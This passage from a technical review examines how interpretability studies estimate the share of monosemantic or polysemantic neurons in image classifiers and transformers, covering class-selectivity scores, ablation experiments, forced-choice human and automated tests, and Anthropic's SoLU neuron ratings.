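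Similar arithmetic shows that "more than 99%" is slightly too high. The neuron with the best informedness, number 3290, scored 0.91 for Monarchs. That score limits false alarms to 9% of the other images, or about 65,000, even if the neuron detects all 1,241 Monarchs. False alarms can therefore make up at most about 98% of the images it selects. The lowest share reported for any neuron is 96%, so the correction barely affects the study's argument.

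It matters which statistic readers see. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, equals (informedness + 1)/2, so the Monarch neuron's informedness of 0.91 is a balanced accuracy of 95.5%. That is well above the 85.6% of Bau and colleagues' airplane neuron, yet Gale and colleagues use the Monarch neuron as evidence against object detectors. They acknowledge that how selective an "object detector" must be is partly a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is a threshold at which a neuron has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

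None of this establishes how many meanings the Monarch neuron has, because that depends on what the false alarms show, and the study does not sort them. ImageNet's five other butterfly classes have up to 1,300 photographs each, so they could supply only about 6,500 of the false alarms, and the reported figures imply at least 24,000. The rest could share a feature such as orange and black patterning, or be unrelated. Gale and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to unknown features weakly correlated with the category.

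They also checked 49 neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses, and looked at the 100 that most activated each neuron. No neuron had more than 58 buses in its top 100, and the GoogLeNet neuron with the highest IoU for buses had none. Still, for a VGG-16 neuron with 45 buses in its top 100, buses are 150 times as common in that top 100 as in the dataset. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" counts as a mistake.

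### Asking people to name synthesised images

Class labels cannot reveal a concept that is missing from ImageNet, so Gale and colleagues also asked people to look for shared concepts in generated images. For each neuron, they used a generator network to produce 100 images meant to activate the neuron strongly while looking realistic and varied. Five or six paid volunteers viewed each set and answered whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. The volunteers learned from practice examples to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

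| Layer | Neurons tested | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| fc8 (output) | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% |

Training assigns each output neuron exactly one class, yet about 41% of them failed, perhaps because some classes are hard to recognise or some of the synthesised images are poor. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a neuron lacks a single meaning. The ban on colours and textures should also make many conv5 neurons fail, since Network Dissection matched a large share of such neurons to textures. Raters employed by Bau and colleagues, who saw photographs and had no such ban, found 76% of conv5 neurons interpretable, though their AlexNet was trained on scenes.

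When people did agree, their labels often contradicted the other measures. For the conv5 neurons that passed, people's labels matched the class of the most activating photograph 34% of the time and never matched the CCMAS class. Only about eleven conv5 neurons passed, so these percentages are rough. For one of them, neuron 183, every participant saw an object in the generated images, and the label they gave was "dogs". Its most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but its CCMAS class was "monitor". In the output layer, where the right answer is known, people's labels matched both measures about 95% of the time.

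### Whether a network needs class-selective neurons

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted CCMAS from neuroscience to find out whether selective neurons matter more to a network's performance, not to estimate how many neurons are polysemantic. They ablated neurons by fixing their activations at zero and measured how much the network's performance dropped.

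Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's class selectivity was a poor predictor of how much ablating it harmed the network. The rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095 in a network that recognised handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so ablating the more selective neurons tended to do less harm there, although nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, ablating selective neurons was no more harmful than ablating others. The researchers concluded that studying networks through their most selective neurons may be misleading, but noted that they had tested only class selectivity and that the result might not extend to neurons selective for other features.

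Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that removing one neuron hardly affects overall accuracy, then looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For more than half of the conv5 neurons, removal caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class, and the more selective a neuron was, the larger its worst drop tended to be.

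With hundreds of classes, the largest drop in accuracy for any one class will look large partly by chance. To control for this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues also ablated random mixtures of neurons, and found that individual neurons caused larger worst-case drops. That supports the view that neurons specialise, though usually in something that several classes share, such as beds, which matter for both bedrooms and hostels.

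Ablation still only shows what happens when a finished network loses a neuron it learned to use. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed the training. They added the average selectivity of the neurons to the quantity that training optimises, so that they could push it up or down:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its average selectivity fell almost to zero. Increasing selectivity harmed every network Leavitt and Morcos tried. Selectivity could have moved from single neurons into combinations of neurons, so they searched for the most selective combinations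 and found that these had become less selective too.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, because a trained network can rely on its bed neuron even if a differently trained network would manage without one. Class selectivity depends on how a network is trained. Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can have very different shares of class-selective neurons, so a percentage measured in one AlexNet may not hold for another. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a misleading guide to how networks function.

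### One meaning spread over many classes

A neuron that detects stripes may respond to zebras, tigers, deckchairs and shirts. It has one meaning, but the images that activate it most come from many classes, so its precision is low. If it responds equally to 200 of 1,000 classes and not at all to the rest, its CCMAS is 0.67, well below the 0.9 cut-off. A neuron that responds equally to two breeds of cat and two types of car, but to none of the other 996 classes, has a CCMAS of 0.99, even though nearly everyone would call it polysemantic. A study that treated low CCMAS as evidence of polysemanticity would misclassify both neurons.

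Evidence from training has the same problem. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation lowered the class selectivity of neurons but increased the total information each neuron carried about an image's class. Neurons in those networks evidently respond differently to several classes. Class averages cannot show whether this is because the neurons respond to unrelated things or to one feature, such as stripes, that only some classes have.

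Subtracting the fc7 results from 100% therefore doesn't give a polysemantic share. CCMAS is still useful for questions about classes, and *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) uses it to measure how well neurons discriminate between them. The question Dravid and colleagues put to their AI judge is better suited to counting meanings, because a stripe detector can pass it whatever classes the stripes belong to.

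## Testing whether people can predict what activates a vision neuron

In a forced-choice task, participants study images that strongly activate a neuron, then predict which of two new images also activates it strongly. Each prediction is either right or wrong, whereas judges who are asked if a neuron's images share a feature must decide for themselves how much similarity is enough. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task to compare nine image classifiers and found that none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old.

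### What a participant sees

Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine reference images on the right of the screen that strongly activate a neuron and nine on the left that activate it least. Between them were two query images, one from each end of the neuron's activation range. Participants answered the question "Which image at the center matches the Right References better?" and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time.

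Nobody has to name the pattern, so a neuron that responds to a texture with no common name can still score well. Raters who accept or reject a written phrase, as in the check on Network Dissection, cannot credit such a neuron unless somebody describes the texture in words. But a participant can answer correctly without thinking that the nine references belong together, just by noticing that one query resembles one of them.

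The photographs came from ImageNet's training set of about 1.3 million. For each neuron, the researchers ranked them by the channel's average activation and prepared 20 trials, using the top 180 photographs as references and the next 20 as queries. They did the same at the bottom of the ranking. Every strongly activating query therefore came from the top 0.015% of photographs.

In a second version of the task, the queries were again photographs, but the references were synthetic images optimised to activate the neuron, or to activate it as little as possible. Synthetic images might help because features in photographs rarely appear alone. For example, the photographs that most activate a feather detector will mostly show birds, so a participant cannot tell whether the neuron responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky.

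### Accuracy across nine models

Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 randomly chosen neurons per model in their main comparison, and their full dataset covers 767 neurons. Online workers gave about 30 answers per neuron. They submitted 133,310 responses in total, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. Workers failed these checks for reasons such as missing obvious test questions or finishing implausibly fast.

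With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) read 83% for ResNet-50 off the study's chart. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored below GoogLeNet, but most differences between models were not statistically significant.

Synthetic reference images gave lower accuracy than photographs in all seven models tested with them. The researchers left out the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for them. Synthetic images worked best for GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, but photographs were still far more helpful for both.

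These results all come from the easiest version of the task. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, the researchers also drew queries from the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations, which is around the 13,000th most activating photograph out of 1.3 million. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th percentile. Neurons that people predicted well in the easy task were not reliably predictable in the harder ones.

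Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair, since a neuron might behave differently at lower activations. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet neurons and found a single smooth peak for each, with no separate bump at the top. They took this as a sign that the neurons behave the same way on the harder queries as on the reference images. I don't think the plots can show this, because cats and cars could activate a neuron over overlapping ranges and together produce one smooth peak. The drop in performance could come from other meanings that appear at lower activations, or from fainter examples of a single meaning.

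### Why 80% accuracy is not 80% of neurons

An average accuracy of 80% does not mean that people understood 80% of the neurons. They could have been right 80% of the time on every neuron, or always right on 60% of neurons and guessing on the rest. To get a share from the average, one has to assume that neurons fall into two groups. If people are right with probability u on the neurons they understand and v on the others, the share they understand is

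share = (average accuracy − v) / (u − v)

The result depends heavily on u and v, which the experiment does not measure:

| Accuracy on understood neurons (u) | Accuracy on the others (v) | Share understood if the average is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 95% | 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 65% | 50% |

Applying a cut-off to each neuron's accuracy would avoid the two-group assumption, but 30 answers per neuron give a noisy score. A neuron with a true accuracy of 80% would usually score between 65% and 95%. If people were only guessing, they would still get 20 or more of the 30 answers right for about 5% of neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues report considerable differences between neurons in the same model, but they compared averages and set no cut-off.

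The sample also complicates any estimate for a whole network. The researchers picked a layer at random, then a neuron within it, so a neuron in a narrow layer was more likely to be picked than one in a wide layer. Later layers in convolutional networks are usually wider, so an average over all neurons would give them more weight than this sample did. Many sampled units were also outputs of convolution or normalisation layers, taken before the nonlinearity, which stricter definitions would not count as neurons.

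Even if these problems were solved, the test would measure the share of neurons for which people can recognise the most strongly activating images. Treating this as the share of monosemantic neurons assumes that people succeed on neurons with one meaning and fail on neurons with several.

### Replacing the participant with a similarity measure

The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore automated the task. Its Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look.

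Let E₊ be the nine strongly activating references and E₋ the nine weakly activating ones. For a query q, let s(q, E) be its average similarity to the images in E. The score first measures how much closer the query is to E₊ than to E₋:

Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

It then compares the strongly activating query, q₊, with the weakly activating one, q₋:

p = σ((Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)) / 0.16)

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly. Suppose q₊ has an average similarity of 0.60 to E₊ and 0.30 to E₋, while q₋ has 0.35 and 0.45. The difference is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40, which gives p = σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92. A neuron's MIS is its average p over 20 trials. (The published formula multiplies by 0.16, but then p could never exceed about 0.66, well below the published scores, so 0.16 is presumably a divisor.)

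The researchers fitted only one number to human answers, the constant 0.16, using 5% of the neurons in the 2023 dataset. The MIS had a correlation with human accuracy of 0.80 for individual neurons and 0.98 for model averages. Because human accuracy on each neuron was a noisy measure based on about 30 answers, the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 for individual neurons.

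They also tested its predictions. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested neurons with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the human task to 236 people. The high group had an average MIS of 0.99 in both models, and the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Human accuracy came close to these values. The MIS is therefore a good substitute for human answers in this task, and it shares their limits as a measure of polysemanticity.

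Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The 95th-percentile neuron scored about 0.95 in every model. Most of the variation between models came from their lowest-scoring neurons.

The researchers examined 15 models more closely. In models whose scores varied little or moderately, the scores formed a single hump with a tail of low values, which doesn't fit a division into understood and not-understood neurons. In the models with the widest spread, a second cluster of neurons scored only slightly above 0.5, and the researchers describe these as mostly uninterpretable. The size of that cluster would be closer to an estimate of prevalence than any average score is, but it wouldn't explain why those neurons score low. The scores exclude neurons whose output never changes, which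 make up more than 5% of the units in 22 of all the models studied.

A year earlier, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler measure. Its interpretability index is the average similarity between pairs of the five images that activate a neuron most, without comparing them to weakly activating images. The paper mainly measures similarity with LPIPS, an older metric based on an image classifier's internal activations.

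Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against people by simulating the forced-choice task, choosing the query closest to any one of the nine strongly activating references. In the early layers of ResNet-50, the simulation's agreement with human choices reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in later layers, so they limited most of their analysis of artificial networks to an early layer. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later found that LPIPS ranked whole models about as well as DreamSim but was worse at scoring individual neurons.

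Klindt and colleagues' index has arbitrary units, so it has no natural cut-off. In one analysis they called the 128 neurons below the median "uninterpretable" and the 128 above it "interpretable". That split is useful for comparing the two halves, but the 50% follows from using the median and is not an estimate of how common interpretable neurons are. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also scores neurons by how alike their top images are. Its score agreed well with the judgements of 71 people over 1,000 questions, but those people judged similarity rather than predicting activations.

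### Comparing neurons with learned directions

If a neuron responds to several patterns, some combination of neurons might separate them. Colin and colleagues tested this by running the forced-choice task on neurons and on directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. Across three experiments, they recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the checks, and collected 16,835 responses. Each participant saw only neurons or only directions.

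They chose 80 neurons from each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used the whole layer's activations on those images to learn ten directions. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates a table A of activations as

A ≈ ZDᵀ

where each column of D is a direction and Z records how much of each direction an image contains. None of the entries can be negative. Of the ten directions, they kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images, then built new trials from the images that activated that direction most.

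The first experiment closely followed the earlier protocol, and participants could sometimes choose the correct query without knowing what the neuron responded to. In one trial, for example, the weakly activating references and one of the queries all showed monkeys, so participants could pick the other query. For the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating references from the same or related ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones.

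| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, original protocol | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| II, matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| III, matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

All three differences were statistically significant. Matching categories lowered accuracy on neurons by only 2.6 points, so this shortcut may account for little of the original score. But the researchers looked through the trials by hand and concluded that the matching had only partly worked.

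ResNet50 did better than VGG16 on directions, but the two networks did not differ significantly on neurons. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 has more superposition. As evidence, they measured how closely each learned direction lined up with a single neuron, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all neurons) to 1 (one neuron only). The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16.

The higher scores for directions fit the view that many neurons mix patterns, but they don't show how many do. A 4.4-point gap could come from a small improvement on most neurons or a large one on a few. Part of the gap may also come from the methods themselves, which look for groups of images with similar activations. Klindt and colleagues found directions that scored higher than neurons even in untrained networks, which have learned no features to mix.

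Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also learned directions with sparse autoencoders. In a ResNet50 layer whose neurons had an average MIS of 0.854, the directions averaged up to 0.922 when there were ten times as many of them as neurons. In a GoogLeNet layer whose neurons already averaged 0.912, the researchers saw no strong benefit.

### How many meanings a high score allows

Colin and colleagues expect accuracy to drop when a neuron's top images are varied, as they would be for a polysemantic neuron. How far it drops depends on how participants solve the task. Imagine someone who answers correctly whenever at least one of the nine references shows the same kind of thing as the strongly activating query, and otherwise guesses. If a neuron has k equally common meanings and the references are a random sample, the expected accuracy is

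accuracy = 1 − ½(1 − 1/k)⁹

| Meanings (k) | Chance that no reference matches the query | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| 20 | 63.0% | 68.5% |

This participant would score almost perfectly on a neuron that responds to cats and cars, and would match the average human score on one with ten unrelated meanings. Real participants are less reliable, and a mix of unrelated references probably confuses them. Still, high accuracy is possible for a neuron with several meanings, as long as the references show all of them.

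Ruling out the wrong query image raises scores further, because this can work whatever the neuron's other images show. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticises the forced-choice task for allowing such shortcuts and argues that they make the effective chance level differ between models. If so, 50% is the wrong baseline for some models, and the same accuracy can reflect different amounts of understanding.

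The automated versions differ in how a second meaning affects the result. Suppose two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.7 and two images of different kinds have a similarity of 0.2. A neuron that responds only to cars then gets an MIS of about 0.96. A neuron whose references are five cars and four cats, and whose queries are equally often cars and cats, gets about 0.83, because each query resembles only about half of the references. That is still within the range of averages for whole models. Klindt and colleagues' simulation would answer correctly every time for both neurons, because it uses only the closest reference.

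Like other tests based on top-activating examples, this one can also miss a second meaning. If a neuron responds to cats in the top 200 photographs and to cars from about the 5,000th onwards, no participant in the easy task will see a car among the strongly activating images. A second meaning that does appear in the top 200 has little effect if it is rare. If it accounts for 10% of those images, the imaginary participant loses only about two percentage points.

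Low scores are just as hard to interpret. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a ResNet-50, its average MIS rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that neurons detect simple features such as colours early in training and more complex ones later. A complex feature may be hard to recognise from nine photographs even if it is the only thing the neuron detects.

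A more direct test for several meanings would be to look for separate groups among the reference images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) does this by splitting a neuron's top examples into two clusters and measuring how far apart their meanings are. This could detect the cat-and-car neuron that passes the forced-choice task, if both cats and cars appear among its top examples.

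## Quick human ratings of transformer neurons: the SoLU study

In an experiment from June 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that about 35% of the neurons in their standard transformers looked interpretable. They allowed only a minute or two per neuron, although judging a language model's neurons means reading text, which takes longer than looking at pictures. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had designed a new activation function called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. They rated neurons to find out whether SoLU made them easier to understand, using the standard transformers for comparison.

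### Making neurons compete

GeLU, the nonlinearity in many transformers, acts on each neuron separately. It is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which divides a total of 1 among all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

If a layer has four neurons with inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1, GeLU outputs about 4.0, 0.85, 4.0 and 0.85, while SoLU outputs about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. In SoLU, the large inputs push the outputs of the other neurons close to zero. This mostly removes a feature that produces small activations in many neurons, but preserves one that has its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues hoped this would make networks more likely to align features with single neurons.

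SoLU on its own made a model perform about as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread. All the SoLU models in the rating experiment included the LayerNorm, but the raters saw the activations from before this step.

### Twenty snippets per neuron

The raters were three of the paper's authors. The paper credits the quantitative analysis to Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive. For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red showed where and how strongly it fired, so the rater could skim for a common theme.

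After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings, and not interpretable otherwise. The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as example rules, so a rule could be narrow or quite broad.

The neurons came in random order, and the raters did not know which model each one belonged to. This protected the comparison between SoLU and standard models from bias, which mattered because the raters were testing their own invention. The percentages themselves could still be inaccurate, because a lenient rater would pass too many neurons from both kinds of model.

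Elhage and colleagues tested models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. At each size, they drew 60 neurons from the standard model and 60 from the SoLU model. They drew another 60 from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660 neurons.

Sixty neurons from a 64-layer model is less than one per layer, so the sample is too small to compare layers. The layers probably did differ, since Elhage and colleagues write that, before SoLU, they had made almost no progress in understanding early MLP neurons despite significant effort. The overall 35% may therefore combine a much lower share in early layers with a higher one elsewhere.

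### Pass rates and their margins of error

| Model size | Standard | LayerNorm only | SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about halfway between the other two (16 layers only) | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | not tested | 42% |

The 33% for the largest standard model corresponds to 20 passes out of 60. A count this small leaves a wide margin of error, which the Wilson formula in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, can estimate. If p is the observed share, n the number of neurons and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, then

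interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 20/60 and n = 60, this gives (0.365 ± 0.124) / 1.064, or about 23% to 46%. Even if the raters made no mistakes, the share of the model's neurons that would pass could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

Combining the four smaller standard models gives 240 neurons, which narrows the interval for a 35% pass rate to about 29% to 41%. This treats the four as a single population, which seems reasonable because Elhage and colleagues found similar rates in all of them. The difference between 35% and SoLU's 60%, with 240 neurons in each group, has an interval of roughly 16 to 34 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain SoLU's advantage in these models.

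The result at 64 layers is much less certain. A rise from 33% to 42% is about five more neurons out of 60. The interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 26, so SoLU may have made no difference at this size, or helped as much as it did in the smaller models. The drop in the SoLU pass rate, from about 60% in the smaller models to 42%, is harder to attribute to chance.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. They got the same impression from informally exploring the 64-layer model. If so, a neuron could have a single meaning and still fail the test because that meaning is difficult. Alternatively, they suggest that something about very deep models, or how they train, weakens SoLU's effect. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

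The control's pass rate was about halfway between those of the standard and SoLU models, which suggests that LayerNorm alone provides some of the benefit. But this rate is similarly imprecise. If 28 of the control's 60 neurons passed, the interval is about 35% to 59%, which covers nearly the whole gap between the other two models.

All these intervals account only for chance in which neurons were sampled. They also apply only to models like the ones Anthropic trained, which resembled GPT-3 but were trained on longer passages of text and a larger proportion of books, among other differences. Elhage and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for transformers in general.

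### One rater's stricter standard

One rater passed about 20% of the neurons in the standard models, while the other two passed about 40%. All three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons.

Elhage and colleagues discussed this after learning which neurons came from which model. Their impression was that the stricter rater was less willing to ignore small activations. For example, if a neuron fires strongly on composers' names and faintly on scattered punctuation, one rater might dismiss the punctuation as noise, while another might take it as evidence against the proposed rule. The instructions asked about only the strongest firings, which supports the first rater's approach, but they didn't specify how strong a firing had to be to count.

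This could also explain why the raters agreed about SoLU. The function shrinks small activations before the raters see them, so a strict rater has less to object to. If so, the agreement does not show that SoLU neurons are clear-cut cases, because the raters could barely see the evidence most likely to divide them.

The study does not report whether the three raters judged the same neurons, so readers cannot calculate how often two raters agreed about a neuron. Different samples are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the strict rater and the other two. If each rater had judged a separate third of the 300 standard neurons, the strict rater would have passed about 20 of 100 and the others about 80 of 200, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

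The simple average of the three rates is 33%, close to the published 35%. That figure seems to combine two standards, so a different panel rating the same models could have halved it or raised it slightly. Elhage and colleagues note that SoLU's benefit might be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, but hesitate to draw a strong conclusion from one rater.

### Mistakes in both directions

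Elhage and colleagues asked only whether a neuron suggested a plausible interpretation after a little human attention, because investigating hundreds of neurons thoroughly would have been impractical. They did not expect every quick judgement to be right. Anthropic's abstract for the paper limits the claim to neurons that seem understandable "on quick investigation".

A false negative is a neuron with a simple, correct explanation that the rater does not find in time. The researchers also discuss the possibility that a neuron represents a single concept that is alien to people, in which case extra time might not help.

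A false positive is a neuron whose apparent explanation would prove wrong on closer inspection. The raters were especially prone to one kind of false positive because they saw negative examples only when these happened to be in the same snippet as a strong firing. Negative examples are texts that fit the proposed rule but leave the neuron inactive.

For example, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in one of their SoLU models that appears to fire on numbers only when they count people. A rater who saw "twelve jurors" and "40 passengers" might conclude that it fires on all numbers. An unhighlighted price or date in the snippets would correct this mistake, but the snippets might not include one. The rater would then mark the neuron interpretable for the wrong reason, even though it may well have a single meaning. Missing negative examples can therefore make a description too broad without affecting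 whether the neuron is polysemantic.

Neurons with two meanings can pass the 80% rule. If a rater counts each of the 20 snippets as one firing, a neuron passes even when four snippets don't fit its main meaning. A neuron with an unrelated second meaning behind 20% of its strong firings would pass about 63% of the time, depending on which snippets the rater saw. At 30%, it would still pass about 24% of the time. The allowance is reasonable for a noisy test, but a neuron rated "interpretable" may still have a second, less frequent meaning.

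Weak activations are probably a larger source of error, since the raters selected for strong ones. Elhage and colleagues studied this in a SoLU neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples, taken at many activation levels, by whether they fitted that explanation, once for activations before the LayerNorm and once for activations after it. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to "left" or "right" after the LayerNorm. The check was informal and he knew which examples were which, but the researchers considered the effect too striking to dismiss.

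This may be because LayerNorm divides by the spread of the whole layer's activations. When no neuron is strongly active, that spread is small, so the division enlarges the faint activations that SoLU had suppressed. The next part of the network uses these enlarged values, so the raters saw a cleaner version of the SoLU neurons than the network uses. This makes the 60% harder to trust than the 35%.

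### The researchers' later doubts

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper that they had become "more pessimistic about this metric". They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least when someone tries to make the strong activations monosemantic. They now think the metric is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models, although consistent top examples may still show that a neuron represents one feature more strongly than others.

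This caveat applies to both headline figures. It applies most directly to SoLU's 60%, because SoLU was an attempt to make strong activations cleaner. The standard models weren't designed to look good on this test, but their 35% could still be too high as an estimate of monosemantic neurons, because the raters saw no more of the weak activations in those models than in the SoLU models.

The caveat refers readers to a follow-up, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which rates neurons over their whole activation range. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar problem in a newer standard model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. Its neurons scored about as well for monosemanticity as the learned features of a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate an MLP layer, when judged on their strongest activations, but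 noticeably worse when judged on examples from the full range.

Bricken and colleagues also explain why competition between neurons may not be enough to give each one a single meaning. They imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D. Each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is

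¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is only one neuron and so no feature can be spread over several. Bricken and colleagues still found polysemantic neurons when they trained real models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which is a stricter limit than SoLU imposes.

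Some later researchers have nevertheless treated the ratings as a count of single-feature neurons. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tests its neuron-interpretation algorithm on a six-layer SoLU model, on the grounds that such models have more neurons that represent a single feature. The ratings support the narrower claim that more SoLU neurons appear to follow one rule when they fire strongly.

### Why the other 65% are not all polysemantic

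The rating form had only two answers, so a neuron whose snippets split between football and chemistry got the same mark as one whose snippets showed no pattern. A clear split is good evidence of polysemanticity, but a neuron with no visible pattern could have one meaning that is hard to recognize, several meanings or no clear role. Elhage and colleagues do not report how many neurons failed for each reason. They describe many transformer neurons as apparently polysemantic but give no percentage.

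The estimate would also depend on how strict the raters were. Subtracting each rater's pass rate from 100% gives a polysemantic share of about 80% for one rater and 60% for the others. The raters may have agreed about what the neurons responded to and differed only over whether faint activations counted.

Not all the neurons that passed are monosemantic, even if every rater applied the rule correctly. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to a mixture of languages other than English. They regard this as a natural case of superposition, because languages rarely appear together and can share a neuron without much confusion. Under the SoLU instructions, a rater could call "text that is not in English" a single category and pass the neuron.

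The experiment did not measure how many neurons failed for reasons other than polysemanticity or how many passed despite having several meanings. Without those counts, the result can't be corrected for rater error, and the true polysemantic share in these models could be above or below 65%.

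## Rating neurons over their full activation range

The raters in the SoLU study saw only text that strongly activated a neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues sampled text from every level of activation, and the typical neuron scored zero for interpretability. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, mainly to compare its neurons with learned features. A learned feature is a weighted combination of neurons, found by training a second network (a sparse autoencoder) to reconstruct the layer's activations using only a few such combinations at a time.

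### Meanings that never reach the top of the list

A neuron's top examples can all share one meaning even if another meaning activates it just as often, only less strongly. Arabic in the one-layer model is a similar case. Bricken and colleagues had found a learned feature for Arabic script, and the neuron whose activations followed it most closely over about 40 million tokens was neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic makes up only a small fraction of its activations. When they searched the layer for neurons with Arabic among their top 20 examples, they found only one. It had one Arabic example and eighteen English ones, so it was evidently not neuron 489. Someone labelling all 512 neurons from their top examples would not have learned that neuron 489 responds to Arabic.

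Other neurons in the model respond to things that have less in common than languages do. Neuron 470 responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Another responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

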